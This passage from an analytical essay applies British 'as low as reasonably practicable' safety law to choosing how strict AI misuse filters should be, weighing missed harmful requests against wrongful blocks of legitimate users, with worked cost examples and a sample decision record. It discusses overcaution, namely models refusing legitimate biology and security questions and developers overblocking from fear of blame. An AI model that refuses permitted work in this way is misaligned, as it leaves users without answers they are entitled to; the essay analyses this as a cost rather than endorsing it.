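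The review should give the fallback rate for each field. An 85% reduction would leave 13.5% of biology questions falling back if the rate had been 90%, but only 1.5% if it had been 10%. The review should also give the miss rate on a fixed set of attacks, because a developer could otherwise meet a target for fewer fallbacks just by raising the threshold.

Users also need a way to get a wrong decision reversed. Anthropic's feedback button helps it improve the filter, but doesn't give users who report a mistake the answer they wanted from Fable 5. A reviewer could quickly clear a question about prions, though not a request to redesign a virus. Anthropic could refund the charge for a blocked biology request when a reviewer finds the block was a mistake. The charge would still deter probing, and the refunds would give Anthropic a financial reason to make fewer mistakes.

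## What counts as a disproportionate burden?

A developer that stops tightening a check has decided that further protection isn't worth the burden. The marginal rule for choosing a setting gives equal weight to a dollar of burden and a dollar of harm, but British safety law favours protection, allowing an employer to leave out a safety measure only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk the measure would remove. Safety specialists call a risk reduced to this point "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

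### The test in British safety law

The leading case arose after the side of an underground road in a coal mine fell and killed a worker. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to keep such roads secure unless they could prove that this wasn't reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board argued that supporting this road would mean supporting every road in every mine, which would cost too much, but it lost. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a summary from an advice organisation, the Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this road, although more than half of the existing roads had supports. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and must do so before any accident.

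The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, bases its guidance on this case. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that employers must adopt a measure even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth. They may omit it only if

*S* > *D* × *B*,

where *S* is the sacrifice, *B* is the value of the risk reduction and *D* is the disproportion factor, which rises with the size of the risk. HSE has no formula for *D*. As a rule of thumb, one of its divisions starts from 2 for low risks to the public, 3 for risks to workers and 10 for high risks to the public.

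HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. If the chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year and the plant will run for 25 years, removing the risk is worth about £9,300. If a cost counts as disproportionate only when it is more than 10 times the benefit, the owner might have to spend up to about £93,000.

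The factor can change which setting an operator should choose. In the earlier example, moving from setting B to the stricter setting C stopped 0.4 more harmful requests a month and blocked 9,000 more legitimate ones. At $0.50 per false block and $2,000 per miss, the move costs $4,500 and averts $800 of harm, a ratio of 5.6. The operator would reject C in an ordinary cost-benefit comparison but would have to adopt it with a factor of 10. With a factor of 2, the operator could stay at B, but only if the harm estimate is reliable. If a miss costs three times as much, the ratio falls to 1.9, which is below 2. HSE warns that estimates may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more and isn't convinced by such narrow results.

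Even if C costs too much for all requests, it may be worthwhile for some. In the mine case, the question was which roads needed support, and HSE still tells inspectors that if a measure would be too expensive everywhere, they should consider it location by location. Suppose using C only on security questions would stop 0.3 more harmful requests and block 1,000 more legitimate ones. This costs $500 and averts $600 of harm, so the operator should do it. Extending C to everything else would cost another $4,000 and avert $200 of harm, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 20.

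HSE also ignores a firm's finances, so under this test a lack of money for computing wouldn't excuse a start-up for omitting a check. An employer can't just copy the rest of its industry either, since a universal practice may still be a poor one. If several options pass the test, the employer must take the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

The courts are less clear than HSE about how large the disproportion must be. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a 2011 UK Supreme Court case about factory noise, Lord Mance wrote that requiring even a "substantial disproportion" was an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. He had already concluded that safety depends on the standards of the time, so his decision didn't depend on this point. In the legal commentary *Factory fit*, O'Leary reads the three judges in the majority as requiring some disproportion but not a gross one.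 The two dissenting judges thought it had to be gross, which is still the test in HSE's guidance.

### Whose costs count?

HSE counts only the sacrifice made by the party with the safety duty, not costs to the public. This works for a factory owner, who pays for a machine guard and loses money if it slows the machine. But when a chatbot wrongly blocks a request, the user bears most of the burden. Taken literally, the test would exclude the $4,500 cost of C's extra false blocks, except for any business the developer lost, so almost any increase in strictness would pass.

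A company that runs an agent for its own staff is more like the factory owner, because it pays for the time they lose.

Some harm to users would count even under HSE's rules. If a safety measure moves the same kind of risk onto other people, HSE subtracts that risk from the measure's benefit. For example, a cybersecurity check that stops a network administrator from patching a server leaves it open to intruders, the danger the check is meant to reduce. If the measure creates a different danger, the employer must control that too, and must drop the measure if the new danger remains greater than the old one. A biology filter that kept patients from understanding urgent test results might create such a danger.

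Lost working time and annoyance aren't safety risks, however, so an AI version of the test should explicitly include users' losses in *S*.

### Applying the test to AI

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) recommends ALARP as a basis for choosing safeguards on models that write code. It doesn't rank the safeguards, because their costs and the models' abilities vary. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies ALARP to neural networks and other complex models in safety-critical engineering. It also counts excessive caution as a harm, since rejecting a good model can deprive society of its benefits.

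*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the safety arguments developers make for advanced models, suggests that ALARP may also help with extreme risks. If the severity of an existential catastrophe is infinite, even a negligible chance of one makes the expected harm infinite. The paper suggests that ALARP eases this problem by focusing on what developers can practicably do about the risk.

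If averting a catastrophe has infinite value, no finite sacrifice can be disproportionate, and a developer would always have to choose the strictest check. The developer therefore needs a finite estimate or some other basis for judgement. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) usually relies on established good practice. For new technology, it expects employers to follow whatever good practice exists and then consider what more they can do.

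### European and company standards

The European Commission first proposed that providers of high-risk AI systems reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) objected that this phrase is not meant literally, and that a vaguely defined state of the art would determine how much risk society bears. It suggested ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise between the Commission's wording and the European Parliament's "as far as technically feasible".

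Article 9 of the AI Act adopted in 2024 uses the Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" and also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Blocking every request is technically feasible, so the phrase alone doesn't determine where a provider should set a threshold. Providers must document how they manage risk, but the article doesn't specify how much weight to give delay or wrongful refusals.

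Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk uses such as recruitment. For the most capable general-purpose models, the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, is more relevant. Developers that sign it define what risk they consider acceptable, include a safety margin, and report why they went ahead and what would undermine their reasoning. These reports give a reviewer much of the necessary information about risk, but the chapter doesn't set how much burden on legitimate users a given reduction in risk can justify.

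Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It published a summary of the internal safeguards report on which it partly based its decision to release GPT-5.6, but the summary doesn't define how much inconvenience to legitimate users would be too much. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the test was whether safeguards could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Both tests set a minimum level of protection without limiting the burden on users.

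Of these standards, only HSE's guidance gives anything close to a rate for weighing costs against harm. Its factors are rough, and they compare an employer's costs with deaths and injuries rather than with refused questions or seconds of waiting.

### Four common justifications

Developers sometimes defend a check by showing that it outperforms current users, as Anthropic did when it compared Claude Code's auto mode with an average user. HSE also starts from the present situation, but then looks for the safest option that isn't grossly disproportionate. Suppose users catch 14% of dangerous actions, one check catches 60%, and a slightly slower check catches 80%. The 60% check is far better than the users but may still be inadequate, because the extra delay of the 80% check may not be grossly disproportionate. The developer needs to test all the practical alternatives on the same actions, count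 false blocks as well as catches, and report results for careful users separately. Comparing a check with current users is most misleading when the developer caused their poor performance, for instance by showing so many prompts that people stopped reading them.

A catastrophic worst case can justify a much heavier burden, but only if it is likely enough. The explosion in HSE's example would cause 360 casualties, yet it is so unlikely that preventing it justifies spending only about £93,000. A developer therefore needs to estimate how much stricter checks would lower the chance of disaster.

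Some blocks can prevent much more harm than others. OpenAI says that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so it worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single task than about universal ones. Stopping an agent that is chaining exploits together should therefore prevent much more harm than blocking one question about a known flaw. Citing the same catastrophe for both makes the second block seem better justified than it is. HSE notes that estimates are usually least certain for rare, severe events, so critics can also be misled if they treat a low probability as precise.

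Developers also point out that a check affects few requests on average. Most people will therefore barely notice it, but the average can hide a heavy burden on specialists, as with the microbiologists. HSE assesses danger for the person most exposed to it, and developers could assess burden the same way. Using C on security questions adds 1,000 false blocks per million requests, or 0.1%. If security professionals send 10,000 of those requests and receive all the added blocks, their false positive rate rises by 10 percentage points. If each block costs them $5 in lost work instead of $0.50, the total burden is $5,000, more than eight times the harm averted. The developer needs error rates for the groups its check is most likely to flag, and an estimate of what each mistake costs them.

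Temporary strictness is easier to justify than permanent strictness if users can postpone the affected work. Similarly, when oil stays in the ground during repairs, HSE lets the company count only the cost of waiting, because the oil isn't lost. A biologist blocked by Fable 5's strict launch filter might have been able to run the same analysis two months later, but a patient with an appointment the next morning needed an answer that day.

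To show that a strict check is temporary, a developer needs the dated review described earlier, a measurable condition for relaxing it, and evidence that a better check is in development. OpenAI promised to keep reducing the burden of GPT-5.6's safeguards, but its system card gives no date or target. Under HSE's guidance, employers may relax a control only if the remaining risk still passes the test.

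### Who decides and who pays

Developers set the default checks and pay for the computing, while users wait longer and go without some answers. Much of the harm from a harmful request that the checks miss falls on third parties who have no say in how strict the checks are, such as the owner of a server that an attacker breaks into. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) protects such people by counting the injuries they avoid as part of a safety measure's benefit, and by requiring whoever controls the danger to prove that they have done enough.

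Business customers that configure their own filters often know their users better than the developer does. A games company can reasonably decide how much swearing to allow in its own chat. It has a much weaker claim to switch off a malware check that its customers complain about, because the victims would be other people. Similarly, someone using an agent can accept a risk to their own files but not to a colleague's.

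Governments can set minimum standards and test developers' claims. In Britain, HSE's inspectors judge whether an employer has done enough, and the courts make the final decision. UK AISI expected further testing to find more ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, but OpenAI decided whether to release the model.

### Pressure in both directions

Competition gives companies a reason to resist stronger protection. In the noise case, according to the judgment, the textile group Courtaulds cited economic and competition grounds in opposing a European proposal for stricter rules. The trial judge found that by the beginning of 1983 Courtaulds knew that noise below the existing limit could damage some workers' hearing.

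AI developers risk losing customers when their models refuse too much, as Joseph Perla reported of his company's users after Fable 5's launch. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and conclude that overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully. These conditions limit a race to weaken checks, but small reductions by several companies could still add up. Britain's Health and Safety Executive tries to avoid this by holding rich and poor firms to the same standard.

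Fear of blame can make a company too strict. HSE doesn't require employers to consider how an accident would affect their reputation, share price or customers, but notes that these concerns often play a significant part in decisions to invest in safer technology. An AI developer may fear one attack traced to its model more than thousands of wrongful refusals. In the earlier example, a company that expected each miss to cost it $50,000 in lost reputation would choose C for everything, even if each miss did only $2,000 of harm to victims. HSE is describing industrial safety, so its observation is only indirect evidence of why AI developers overblock.

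Liability can also discourage companies from investigating a risk. O'Leary notes that employers who knew more than average about noise became liable in 1985, five years before average employers, and suggests that others might prefer to keep "their heads buried in the sand". Similarly, an AI developer that never measures its errors has no damaging figures to disclose. Requiring it to prove that it considered the alternatives beforehand, as the court required of the Coal Board, would remove much of the advantage of not measuring.

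### A decision record others can check

A developer could provide this proof by writing a decision record before launch. The record below is a made-up example for an operator that uses C on security questions and B on everything else.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | C for security questions, B for the rest; approved by the head of safety on 1 March |
| Alternatives tested | No check; A; B for everything; C for everything, rejected because it would cost another $4,000 to avert $200 of harm |
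| Harmful requests missed | 21 of 300 test attacks, or 7% (95% range: 5% to 10%) |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 400 of 200,000, or 0.2% (0.18% to 0.22%) |
| Most affected group | Security professionals: 96 of 800 legitimate questions blocked, or 12% (10% to 14%) |
| Added delay before first token, busiest hour | Median 0 ms; 95th percentile 150 ms; 99th percentile 900 ms |
| Assumed harm and burden | $2,000 per miss, plausibly $700 to $6,000; $0.50 per false block; disproportion factor of 2 |
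| When to revisit | By 1 June, or sooner if a miss proves to cost over $6,000 or a false block costs security professionals over $1.20 |

The $1.20 limit comes from the disproportion test. If each false block costs more than $1.20, the 1,000 extra false blocks would cost more than twice the $600 of harm averted, and the operator could return to B for security questions.

Listing the assumptions lets a reviewer change any they disagree with and recalculate the result. A reviewer who thinks a miss costs $50,000 would value the extra protection from using C everywhere at $5,000, more than its $4,000 cost, and choose C. The record should also explain any judgement that the figures don't capture, since HSE doesn't accept a cost-benefit calculation alone as proof that an employer has done enough.

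Developers can't publish everything in such a record. OpenAI left details that might help attackers out of its public summary, and developers could reasonably withhold exact thresholds and examples of missed attacks for the same reason. Delay percentiles, overall false positive rates and review dates would help attackers very little. A developer could publish these and show the rest to a regulator or an independent reviewer.
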